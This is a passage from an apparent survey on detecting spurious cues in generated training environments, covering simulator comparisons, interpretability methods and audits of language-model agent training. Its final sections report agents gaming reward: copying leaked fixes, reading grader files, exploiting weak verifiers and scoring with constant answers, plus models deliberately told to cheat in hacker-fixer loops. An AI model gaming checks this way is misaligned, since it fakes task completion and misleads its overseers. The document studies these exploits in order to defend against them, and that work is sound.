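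A change in the dynamics (how things move and respond to actions) can have the same effect. If version 2 adds icy floors, agent 1 may slide past the cheese without having learned anything spurious. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this can matter by running one pedestrian-warning system in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, with only a straight road, a car and a pedestrian. A search in PreScan found 229 collisions or near misses in which the system failed to detect the pedestrian. Only 78 of these were still failures in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the other 151, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, so most of the disagreement didn't come from the warning system. Of 236 failures found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 were also failures in PreScan.

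Training seeds also affect $D$. Suppose an agent's drop between versions varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.15. With one agent per version, the standard error of $D$ is about 0.21, so a value of 0.34 could be luck. With ten agents per version, the standard error falls to about 0.07, and luck is unlikely to explain the same value. Testing the original two agents on more levels would help little, because if the scores are success rates over 1,000 levels each, the choice of levels adds an error of only about 0.02.

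Some simulators also give different results when nothing has changed. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five runs of the same scenario with the same seed in CARLA, a driving simulator, produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics diverged. A tester should therefore first run each agent twice on the same version to see how much the results differ without any change to the generator.

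### One agent on two versions

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the Procgen suite of generated games. They trained agents on levels in a fixed order. An agent started on the first level, moved to the next when it succeeded and went back to the first when it failed. It rarely got beyond the twentieth level. The researchers then tested the agents on levels in random order.

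In most of the 16 games, the agents had become competent on the first several levels, but the test showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. Both sequences used the same generator at the same difficulty setting, so harder levels are an unlikely explanation. The fixed order was the regularity, and it let the agents memorise what came next. This result is relevant to comparing versions of a generator, but the experimenters created the difference deliberately and knew what to expect. They also didn't test the reverse, with agents trained on random sequences and tested on the fixed one.

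People who test driving systems often run one system in several simulators, but they usually treat disagreement between the simulators as a nuisance. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, search for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails in every simulator. They call failures that occur in only some simulators "invalid" and give them lower priority. When they searched with a single simulator, on average only 47% of the failures were valid. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) also gives priority to failures on which two simulators agree. It found that combining the two predicted failures in a third simulation, modelled on a particular vehicle, better than using either alone.

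This makes sense for testing whether a car will leave a real road, but it would be a mistake when looking for learned regularities, because a system that relies on a quirk of one simulator should succeed there and fail elsewhere. One of the driving systems in the 2025 study had been trained in CARLA and failed consistently in the three simulators used for testing. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco retrained it on data from all three before their experiments. That was reasonable for a fair test, but someone looking for shortcuts would have investigated whether the original failures came from a cue peculiar to CARLA or just from unfamiliar images and physics.

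There may be many such disagreements to investigate. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a more realistic one. The outcome, success or failure, was the same in both simulators in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Most of these matching outcomes were successes, and the car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

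They also trained classifiers to predict from a scenario's settings whether the simulators would agree, and used the predictions to decide when to run the slower simulator. A tester could train a similar classifier on level properties and examine which ones predict that an agent will succeed on one version and fail on the other. This could narrow down the cause, but only to properties that someone had listed.

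### Two agents on the same levels

DELTA, a tool by He, Shi and colleagues, compares two agents. It first runs CureFuzz, the curiosity-driven fuzzer, on the agent under test for two hours and records every episode. It trains a second agent, the challenger, on these recordings alone. It then searches for another two hours for starting positions from which the challenger earns more reward than the original agent, and reports each one as a case of suboptimal behaviour.

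DELTA found an average of 2,518 cases per environment, from 106 in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) to 5,450 in Acrobot (swinging a two-part pendulum up to a target height). Any excess reward counted, however small, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. In Acrobot, the challenger did better from thousands of starting positions even though its mean score was slightly worse (−84.2, against −81.3 for the agent under test).

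Many of the cases also involved similar behaviour. In MountainCar, a hill-climbing task, DELTA found 3,752 cases, but grouping them by the agent's movements produced only three or four patterns. In Walker2D, a two-legged walking task, it found 1,543 cases, which still formed about 445 patterns at the loosest grouping setting.

For environments with random events, He and colleagues run each agent five times from every starting position and require a statistically significant difference. In a one-legged hopping task with random wind, this left 88 cases, compared with 1,739 without wind. Part of the drop must come from the time taken by the extra runs, since both searches had two hours.

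The cases revealed room for improvement, since training the original agents on the challengers' better episodes raised their average scores in all five environments, by 12% in Walker2D. But DELTA is a poor test for shortcuts, because the challenger learns only from the original agent's behaviour in one version of the environment. A mouse that always runs to the corner would produce few recordings of fetching cheese from anywhere else, so its challenger might well learn to run to the corner too. Training the challenger on another version of the generator would give it a better chance of avoiding the shortcut.

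### The full table

None of these studies fills in all four cells to find an unknown regularity in a level generator. Experiments that move the coin or the cheese come close, since they train agents with and without the pattern, but the experimenters already know which pattern they are breaking. People who wanted to show that two versions were the same came closest to the full design.

In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used an AI coding agent to rewrite five training environments so they ran faster. To check the rewrites, they trained agents in both versions of each environment and tested every agent in both. The table gives average scores over ten training seeds. The last column gives $D$, calculated from these averages with the original as version 1 and the rewrite as version 2.

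| Environment | Trained in original: original / rewrite | Trained in rewrite: original / rewrite | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 28.04 / 28.01 | 28.22 / 28.23 | 0.04 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 1,389 / 1,398 | 1,133 / 1,026 | −116 |
| Pokémon Red | 11.99 / 12.01 | 12.06 / 12.06 | −0.02 |
| Pokémon battles (win rate) | 0.313 / 0.313 | 0.406 / 0.406 | 0 |
| Pokémon card game (win rate) | 0.543 / 0.575 | 0.558 / 0.583 | −0.007 |

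The Pokémon battles show why all four cells are useful. If each agent had played only in the version it trained in, the win rates would have been 0.313 and 0.406, and the versions would have looked different. But each agent did equally well in both versions, so the agents trained in the rewrite were better players. In the card game, both kinds of agent scored about 0.03 higher in the rewrite, and this increase nearly cancels in $D$.

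A small difference could also mean that an experiment was too imprecise to detect a large one. Karten and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. They report that all five environments passed. The HalfCheetah result is puzzling, though, because agents trained in the rewrite had averages 107 points apart, more than the margin of 100. Scores there also varied by around 500 to 640 points between seeds, so HalfCheetah provides the weakest evidence of the five.

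They acknowledge that the check depends on how good the agents are, since a stronger agent may reach situations that weaker ones never see. Searching for regularities depends on the agents in the same way.

Agent comparisons also don't identify which part of an environment causes a difference. When the coding agent rewrote HalfCheetah and could check only whole episodes against the original, it hadn't produced a correct version after 42 attempts. With separate tests for each component, it needed five attempts. The component tests caught specific errors, such as a force with the wrong sign, that had appeared only as a general mismatch when whole episodes were compared.

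A tester with two generator versions can narrow down the cause of a score drop in a similar way. Suppose version 2 differs from version 1 by 16 changes. The tester builds a version with eight of them and runs agent 1 on it. If the score drops, the cause is among those eight, and otherwise it is among the rest. By halving the set each time, the tester finds the change in four steps without training a new agent. This works only if one change causes the drop and the intermediate versions run.

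### Comparing the levels directly

Comparing the two generators' output directly, without an agent, takes much less computation. The tester could count how often each type of tile appears on each square in a large sample from each version, then sort the results by how much the frequencies differ. With the five-by-five generators, cheese on the top-left square would come first, because it appears there in every level from version 1 and in about 4% of levels from version 2.

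Withington and Tokarchuk (2022), in *Compressing and Comparing the Generative Spaces of Procedural Content Generators*, tried a method that shows all the differences at once. They turned each level into a row of tile values, used standard algorithms to compress each row to two numbers, and plotted each level as a point. Their data included 1,000 Super Mario levels from each of nine generators.

The plots were judged by whether levels that were far apart also differed in properties such as the number of enemies. The approach looked promising, although how well it worked varied between games. Plotting levels from several generators together can also show a feature that differs between versions but never changes within one, which a plot of a single generator cannot. But a change in the position of one piece of cheese is tiny in a large maze, and larger differences in the walls could easily hide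 it.

Bazzaz and Cooper describe a related method, generative shift analysis, which Hervé and colleagues introduced in 2023. It examines how a generator's output shifts when someone changes the generator or its parameters.

Direct comparisons can show what changed, but not whether the change matters to an agent. Version 2 might have different wall colours, longer corridors and a new position for the cheese, and the mouse may rely on only one of these features. Direct comparisons are therefore most useful alongside the two-by-two table, which shows whether any of the changes affected what the agents learned.

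### Patterns that both versions share

If both versions put the cheese in the top-left corner, both agents can learn to run there and still score about 0.95 in every cell. $D$ is then zero, and comparing the levels directly also shows no difference in the cheese's position. Karten and colleagues' method has this limitation by design, because a faithful rewrite copies any regularity in the original.

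Software engineers have studied a similar problem. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Some engineers also proposed making testing cheaper by running two versions and treating an output as correct when they agree. This works well only if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. On a million random inputs, most of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if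 failures were independent. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they should have calculated the smallest circle that contains them.

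It's less clear how much a better description of the task would help. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the students' shared failures partly to ambiguous specifications, but Knight and Leveson thought none of their students' common faults came from the specification. Ron and colleagues traced some of their shared failures to ambiguous wording about angles, but the circle mistake was a geometry error.

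Two programs can share a fault and still disagree often enough to expose it. Four of the students' programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which made each fail between 71 and 206 times. But only eight inputs made more than one of the four fail. Comparing almost any two programs would have revealed the fault.

Two versions of a level generator are usually much less independent than these programs. Version 2 is often an edited copy of version 1, so any regularity in the unchanged code appears in both. A tester would have a better chance of exposing it with a new generator, written from a description of the task by someone who hadn't seen the old code. Coding agents make this much cheaper than it was in 1986. In the 2026 experiment, 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the initial tests.

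Even a completely new generator can repeat a regularity if the description it is based on includes it. CoinRun's designers described the aim as collecting a coin at the end of the level, so anyone who followed that description would put the coin there again.

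## Looking inside the agent for cues nobody suspected

If every version of a generator puts the cheese in the top-left corner, neither searching the levels nor comparing the versions will reveal the regularity, but inspecting the agent may. Suppose a mouse trained on the five-by-five grid has a policy that a person can read: below the top row, go up; in the top row, go left. This policy is perfect on all 24 levels the generator can make, but it doesn't depend on where the cheese is. Anyone who reads it can see this fault without running another level or having suspected the cheese's position.

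A neural network's policy is a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. A tester can either apply a method that explains the network's choices or train an agent whose policy is readable from the start. Researchers have tested both approaches on Pong.

### The paddle in Pong

In Atari's version of Pong, the agent and a built-in opponent each slide a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that make each decision in stages:

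1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. In these experiments it read them from the game's memory.
2. A fixed set of functions turns the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses an action from these numbers.
4. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes/no questions, learns to copy the network.

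A person can follow the questions in the decision tree that led to any action in a game. In the Pong example that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree's move depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then looked at how the opponent moves and found the link, mentioned earlier, between its paddle and the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, their heights had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which they think makes the paddle the more dependable guide. This regularity comes from the opponent's behaviour rather than the layout of a level, but it affects training in the same way.

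Once Delfosse and colleagues knew about the paddle, they could easily design a test. They hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing, and both the readable agents and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. Hiding the paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could disrupt an agent by itself, but the DQN and PPO agents also collapsed in the HackAtari test described earlier, where the opponent stayed visible and stood still. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play with the paddle hidden, so the task had never required the cue.

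This is the best case so far for inspection. The researchers found the cue before they had seen the agent fail, in a game that others had used for about a decade. However, the tree could use only the objects and relations on a list its designers had supplied, which included the opponent's paddle. Reading the tree showed which of the listed features the agent used, which is more than a named-feature audit can show, but it could not have revealed a cue outside the list. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their object lists don't describe the walls of a maze.

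### Why the importance maps looked reassuring

An importance map colours each part of a picture by how much it affects the network's output. The simplest kind shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for ordinary Pong agents that couldn't return the ball once the opponent's paddle was hidden. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which would also be expected from sensible play, because an agent needs to know where the ball and its own paddle are, and where the opponent is in order to shoot past it.

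The maps showed where the network was sensitive, and the opponent's paddle did matter, but they didn't show what the network did with the information. The maps would be even less useful for the corner-seeking mouse. The generator always puts the cheese in the corner, so a map that highlights that square fits both goals.

Attention maps can be informative when there are few candidate cues and they sit in different places. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 100 controlled trials on versions of Pong with a second ball, where the experimenters knew which ball earned reward. In those trials, the agents interacted most with whichever ball had received the most attention. Agents trained with a ball that was only a distraction kept some attention on it and still went after it sometimes. However, the experimenters had added the second ball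 themselves, so they knew what to compare.

### Planted cues and people who didn't know about them

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations separately on people and on networks. The networks were image classifiers, not agents, and they judged bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, and dog breed from photographs. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

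To check that a network $f$ had learned the planted signal, they took pictures that it did not assign to the affected class $j$, added the signal, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x+\text{signal})=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big).$$

They called a network affected if it scored above 0.85 and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then tried three families of explanation:

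- Importance maps, in four versions.
- Concept activation, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as examples.
- Training-point ranking, which lists the training pictures that most influenced an answer.

When the tester knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it, the maps highlighted it, but they often highlighted it for clean networks too. The table shows how similar each map is to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

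| Type of map | Hands: affected / clean | Knees: affected / clean | Dogs: affected / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

In the dog photographs, a tester could hardly tell from these scores which network relied on the tag. With simple gradients, the clean networks' maps were slightly closer to the ideal. None of the maps worked reliably for the blurred background.

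Concept activation gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the user tested for them by name. The scores for ordinary medical concepts did not indicate that a network was affected. Training-point ranking also required someone to pick a picture that contained the signal.

A tester who doesn't know about the tag would probably look at ordinary, untagged pictures. On these, three of the four kinds of map differed considerably between affected and clean networks, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown signal. The scores alone don't establish this, because their own rule of thumb classes such values as weak similarity. But a tester with one network has no clean one to compare it with, and wouldn't know which differences matter.

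Their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, is more convincing. Each person saw a dog classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Some were warned that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Among those who weren't, the median rating for affected classifiers was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 with none. Explanations made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty classifier. With training-point ranking, clean classifiers also got a median of 3. Among those who were warned, only people using concept activation rejected the affected classifiers, with a median of 2.

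Later work supports the doubts about explanations of finished models. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tested LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, on synthetic data. Their explanations tended to give plausible reasons for the model's output instead of showing how the model used its input, especially when the data contained spurious correlations.

### Comparing affected and clean models

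*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replied that explanations may contain the evidence even when people can't see it. The team replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 affected and 100 clean image networks from different starting weights. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind. It then judged, from one explanation at a time, whether each of the remaining networks was affected. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

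With importance maps, the classifier was right 98.7% to 100% of the time on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes and 72% to 83% of the time on a set of flat shapes. Across the two sets, its accuracy was 68% to 89% with training-point rankings and 57% to 74% with concept explanations. On the three-dimensional shapes, it still identified the network from importance maps at least 98% of the time even when the picture had no planted signal and came from an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

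The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The information is there, but extracting it required 140 networks already labeled as affected or clean. The experimenters gave the classifier no description of the signal, but they knew what it was because they had planted it in half of the networks. They trained a separate classifier for each signal, and their results don't show whether one trained on stripes would detect a square.

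A tester could compare two versions of a level generator without first naming a regularity to look for. They would train many agents on each version, then see whether a classifier could tell the two groups' importance maps apart on the same levels. If it could, the agents had learned something different from each version, though the difference might be harmless, such as a response to new wall colours. This method would take far more training than the two-by-two table of scores. Its main advantage is that it might work on levels where neither group fails. Cardozo and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so this use is speculative.

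### Policies that people can read

The Pong agents' trees were copies of neural networks, and a copy can differ from the original. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) avoids this by training the decision tree itself with reinforcement learning. Its method, SYMPOL, adjusts the tree's questions and actions together. A separate neural network estimates future reward during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

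Marton applied SYMPOL to DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must get past lava to a goal. During training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The decision tree SYMPOL learned solved the task but contained no rule for finding the goal. The agent kept an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoided the lava.

Marton then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree's rules. Neural-network agents failed in the same way, but their policies had not revealed the problem in advance. A new tree trained on levels with random positions had rules for recognising the goal and walking into it. The case first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024).

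This case matches the readable mouse example from the start of the section almost exactly, and the fault was visible even though the agent did well on every training level. It is weaker evidence about unsuspected cues than the Pong case, because DistShift's designers built it to test for this kind of failure, so Marton had reason to look.

Direct training makes the tree more trustworthy as an explanation. Marton measured the gap between each trained model's reward and the reward of the tree people would read, in units of the scores' spread. The gap was about 2.5 to 3.4 for trees copied from a network and practically zero for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's trees also averaged about 50 nodes (questions and final actions together) on five standard control tasks, compared with 292 for the larger of two kinds of copied tree.

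But trees can't do everything networks can. In a spacecraft-landing task, SYMPOL averaged −57 points, while a neural network averaged 241. Marton also reports difficulty with trees more than ten questions deep and with raw images. A tree that receives named tiles can't pick up a cue like brightness in the green channel, which the maze agents learned from pictures.

A tester can deploy the network and still train a tree on the same generator, just to read what it has learned. If the tree has learned to follow walls, the network may have too, and the tester knows what to change in a test level. But a weak tree may miss a cue that a stronger agent would exploit, so a sensible-looking tree is little evidence that the network ignores spurious cues.

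### Directions in the weight change

Another approach examines how fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes an existing model. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a matrix $\Delta W$ for each part of the network. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts, each with a strength, an input direction (what it responds to) and an output direction (what it adds to the network's activity).

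Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that the strongest part can reveal a spurious pattern without anyone labelling it. Each training example pushes the weights a little. If every example has the same irrelevant slant, those pushes line up and accumulate, while the pushes that teach a varied task point in many directions. Their guarantee has three assumptions:

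1. The spurious pattern pushes in the same direction in every example, although the strength may vary.
2. The task is varied, so its average push spreads roughly evenly over many directions.
3. The spurious push is much stronger than the average task push and the remaining noise. They expect this when the pattern would surprise the original model.

Let $a$ be the average strength of the spurious push, $m$ the size of the average task push and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. If $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the true output and input directions, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ the recovered ones, then

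$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2m}{a\sqrt r}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{a\sqrt N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\tau$ limits how much the task push varies between them. A value of 1 means perfect recovery. Ignoring the last term, suppose the task spreads over 25 directions. If the spurious push is ten times as strong as the task's, the bound is 0.96. If they are equally strong, it is 0.6. If the task is three times as strong, the bound is −0.2, which guarantees nothing because the left side can't be negative. More data shrinks only the last term, so it can't rescue the guarantee when the task dominates.

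Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the method on language models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a coding model on insecure code, which was known to make such models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4.0% on a count that excluded incoherent answers. They then fine-tuned the original model again while blocking changes along the recovered directions. Both figures fell to zero, and the model kept 98% of its performance on the coding task. In another experiment, training on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. With the directions blocked, it rose only to 39.7%.

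These results are good evidence that the recovered directions account for much of the unwanted behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the method can find unsuspected cues, because the researchers chose datasets where its assumptions plausibly held and already knew which side effect to measure. The method also doesn't describe what the directions represent. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which used the same decomposition earlier to monitor language models, measures how closely a new input matches each direction. A tester could collect the inputs that match best and look for what they share, though this would be difficult for the same reasons that interpreting a cluster is. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) splits the training gradients of language models into many shared components instead of looking for one dominant direction. This approach may suit datasets with several patterns.

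For a game-playing agent trained from scratch, the third assumption looks doubtful. Its starting weights are random, so there is no earlier model under which the regularity would be surprising, and the mouse first learns to earn reward by running to the corner. The method might suit an agent that had learned to fetch cheese on varied levels and then trained further on a faulty generator, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't test such agents.

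### Concept circuits need a reference

A network represents many more things than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture. This second network learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as a wheel or a patch of grass.

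Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a related tool that also learns how features in one layer affect features in later layers. Because its weights stay fixed after training, they can read the strength of each connection without choosing an input. The result is a concept circuit, a graph of features and the connections between them. To look for spurious concepts in an image classifier, they take three steps:

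1. Find the feature that most influences the answer for a class, such as "hummingbird".
2. Read how strongly every other feature connects to it.
3. Count how often each of those features appears with it in pictures of the class from three large collections.

A feature counts as spurious if it has a strong connection to a class but rarely appears with it. The method flagged bird feeders for hummingbirds and graffiti for freight cars. Nobody had to supply these concepts in advance, although a person still had to look at pictures to work out what each feature meant. Earlier research had already found both cues, which is some evidence that the method is accurate but doesn't show whether it can find new ones.

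The third step requires pictures in which the pattern doesn't hold. Chen and colleagues define a spurious feature by how rarely it occurs with the class in an "unbiased environment", and they combined three collections to approximate one. For the corner-seeking mouse, the generator's own levels wouldn't work as a reference. The cheese is in the corner in all of them, so the method would class the corner as a genuine cause. A tester would need levels from elsewhere with the cheese in other places, and could then run the mouse on those levels without needing this method.

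Chen and colleagues also used circuits to repair a classifier that relied on the background to tell land birds from waterbirds. Suppressing features that appeared in the circuits for only one kind of background raised the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds pictured against land from 48% to 71%, while suppressing random active features lowered it to 22%. This confirms that the features affected the classifier's answers, but the experimenters had supplied the two backgrounds.

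### Sparse features in agents

Researchers have extracted sparse features from agents, mostly in work that starts with a known failure or a list of concepts. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts a robot policy's features by whether they are more active in failed or successful episodes. This could help explain failures that a search has found, but a tester has no failures to compare while the shortcut still works. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extracts features from a game-playing agent and compares them with concepts that people defined, such as the shape the agent selected. A feature that matched none of those concepts might represent a cue nobody suspected, but someone would have to work out what it meant.

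Agents are also harder to inspect than classifiers because a decision can depend on what happened many steps earlier. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) says existing work on the internal mechanisms of agents is confined to toy environments or static settings. For the agent that followed its partner, the evidence might be spread over a whole episode: which sphere the partner visited, whether a penalty followed, and whether the agent noticed.

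## Shortcuts found while training language-model agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write software, search the web and operate other programs. The models are trained in environments. Each environment has a set of tasks, which correspond to levels, and a verifier, a program that checks the finished work and sets the reward. Developers also use agents to search these environments for flaws, on a much larger scale than in the maze and game experiments.

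Most flaws found while training language-model agents are specific to one task, unlike the coin at the end of a CoinRun level. One kind is a leak. For example, a task may ask an agent to repair a bug when a copy of the repaired code is still on the machine, so the agent can copy it and earn full reward. Another is a broken check, where the verifier accepts work that doesn't do the task. An agent can exploit either kind in one episode, and a recording of that episode can prove that the flaw exists.

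A set of tasks can contain a statistical regularity even if no single task is faulty. Every CoinRun level is reasonable, and most CLadder questions look sound on their own. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many of them. An auditor who reads episodes one at a time can find leaks and broken checks but will usually miss a regularity, because the agent does what it should in each one.

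### 305 fixes during one training run

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, mostly as teams of agents that divide up the work. They audited the environments before training, but then merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories for the environments during the run.

They examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They checked for crashes, scoring errors and known signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. To find shortcuts without relying on a list of known cheats, they also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed the work from each environment's three best sessions to see what it did. The table gives the number of environments in which they fixed each kind of shortcut. Some environments appear in several rows.

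| Flaw | Environments | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal reference answers or hidden test names | 60 | Leak |
| The agent can recover a solution from files, project history or the internet, or alter what the grader trusts | 14 | Leak or broken check |
| The agent's program hands the work to an existing tool | 15 | Broken check |
| The agent's program stores answers to known test inputs | 2 | Broken check |
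| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Regularity across test cases |
| The reward favours needless activity, or pays as much for passive or losing play | 11 | Broken check |

The total of 305 is higher than the number of shortcuts the first audits missed, because many fixes dealt with crashes or wrongly graded work, and many of the publicly released environments were added after the run had started.

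Of these flaws, the constant answers are the closest to a statistical regularity. In one environment, the agent had to write graphics software, and failure was the correct result in 93% of the visible test cases for one function. The three best scores were between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each came from always reporting failure for that function. The best honest program scored 0.37. In another environment, a program that printed an error for every input scored 75% as high as the best honest one, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Any one of those sessions could have been mistaken for poor work, but it was hard to explain so many identical scores that way.

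An agent could still exploit these patterns in one episode, because the test cases all belonged to the same task. Zarov and colleagues mostly fixed them by changing the scoring. Where a program has to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, for example, they used Youden's $J$:

$$J=\text{share of valid inputs accepted}+\text{share of invalid inputs rejected}-1.$$

A program that rejects everything scores $0+1-1=0$, even if 93% of the inputs are invalid. One that guesses by coin toss also averages 0. They recommend confirming that empty, constant and do-nothing policies score about zero in every environment. This check can expose a lopsided set of tests even if no one has identified the feature that makes it lopsided, but it wouldn't catch a shortcut as elaborate as running to a corner.

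*StoreBench*, a simulated online shop, applies the same idea to known exploits. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) audited 756 trials, closed each exploit they found and added it to a scripted policy that tries them all. That policy now averages 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for scripted policies that run the shop honestly. The low score confirms that the old exploits no longer earn high scores, but this test can't reveal new ones.

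The search for leaks, like the search for hidden cues described earlier, has to continue after each repair, because closing one route can expose another. In one of the Avalon environments, Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories. In a later audit, agents had instead fetched the code or the published fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

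### Screening before training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more determined attempt by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team to find the flaws first. The team removed files that could reveal solutions, restricted network access, and then ran a "hack agent" instructed to look for exploits. The agent started from examples seen in early experiments and found many exploits that the team had never observed in training. The team kept repairing the environments and rerunning the agent until it could find no working exploit in any of them.

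The team also had an agent attempt each coding task four times. An auditing agent then judged whether each solution was correct and compared its judgement with the reward. This method can find checks that are too weak or too strict, but it examines one task at a time, so it isn't designed to find patterns across tasks. All the specific shortcuts the team describes are leaks or broken checks.

Auditing continued during training because the model might discover new shortcuts as it improved. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of episodes throughout, though this includes only cheating that the auditors recognised. Each training step used about 25,000 episodes, so even 1% would be about 250 per step. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes similarly combining cleaned environments, restrictions on agents and episode audits, and using the audits to tighten the restrictions.

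Xiaomi later released some of its environments, and Zarov and colleagues trained on them. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, about a fifth, they found the finished code still in the project's history. Xiaomi's team reports removing later history from every task, so the released copies may have differed from those the hack agent had screened. If so, the clean result did not apply to the released copies.

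### Agents told to cheat

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 command-line tasks for agents. They gave three frontier models the task descriptions and told them to pass the checks without doing the work. The models could exploit 323 of the tasks, or 16%. A language model classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing attempts as cheating. The team checked the first 49 exploitable environments by hand and found no false alarms.

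*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives a higher figure of 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. It reports the same number of cheating attempts, so the increase probably comes from how the teams counted tasks. Both audits found leaks and broken checks.

To repair such tasks, Zhong and colleagues use three agents in a loop:

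1. A hacker tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the check to block the exploit.
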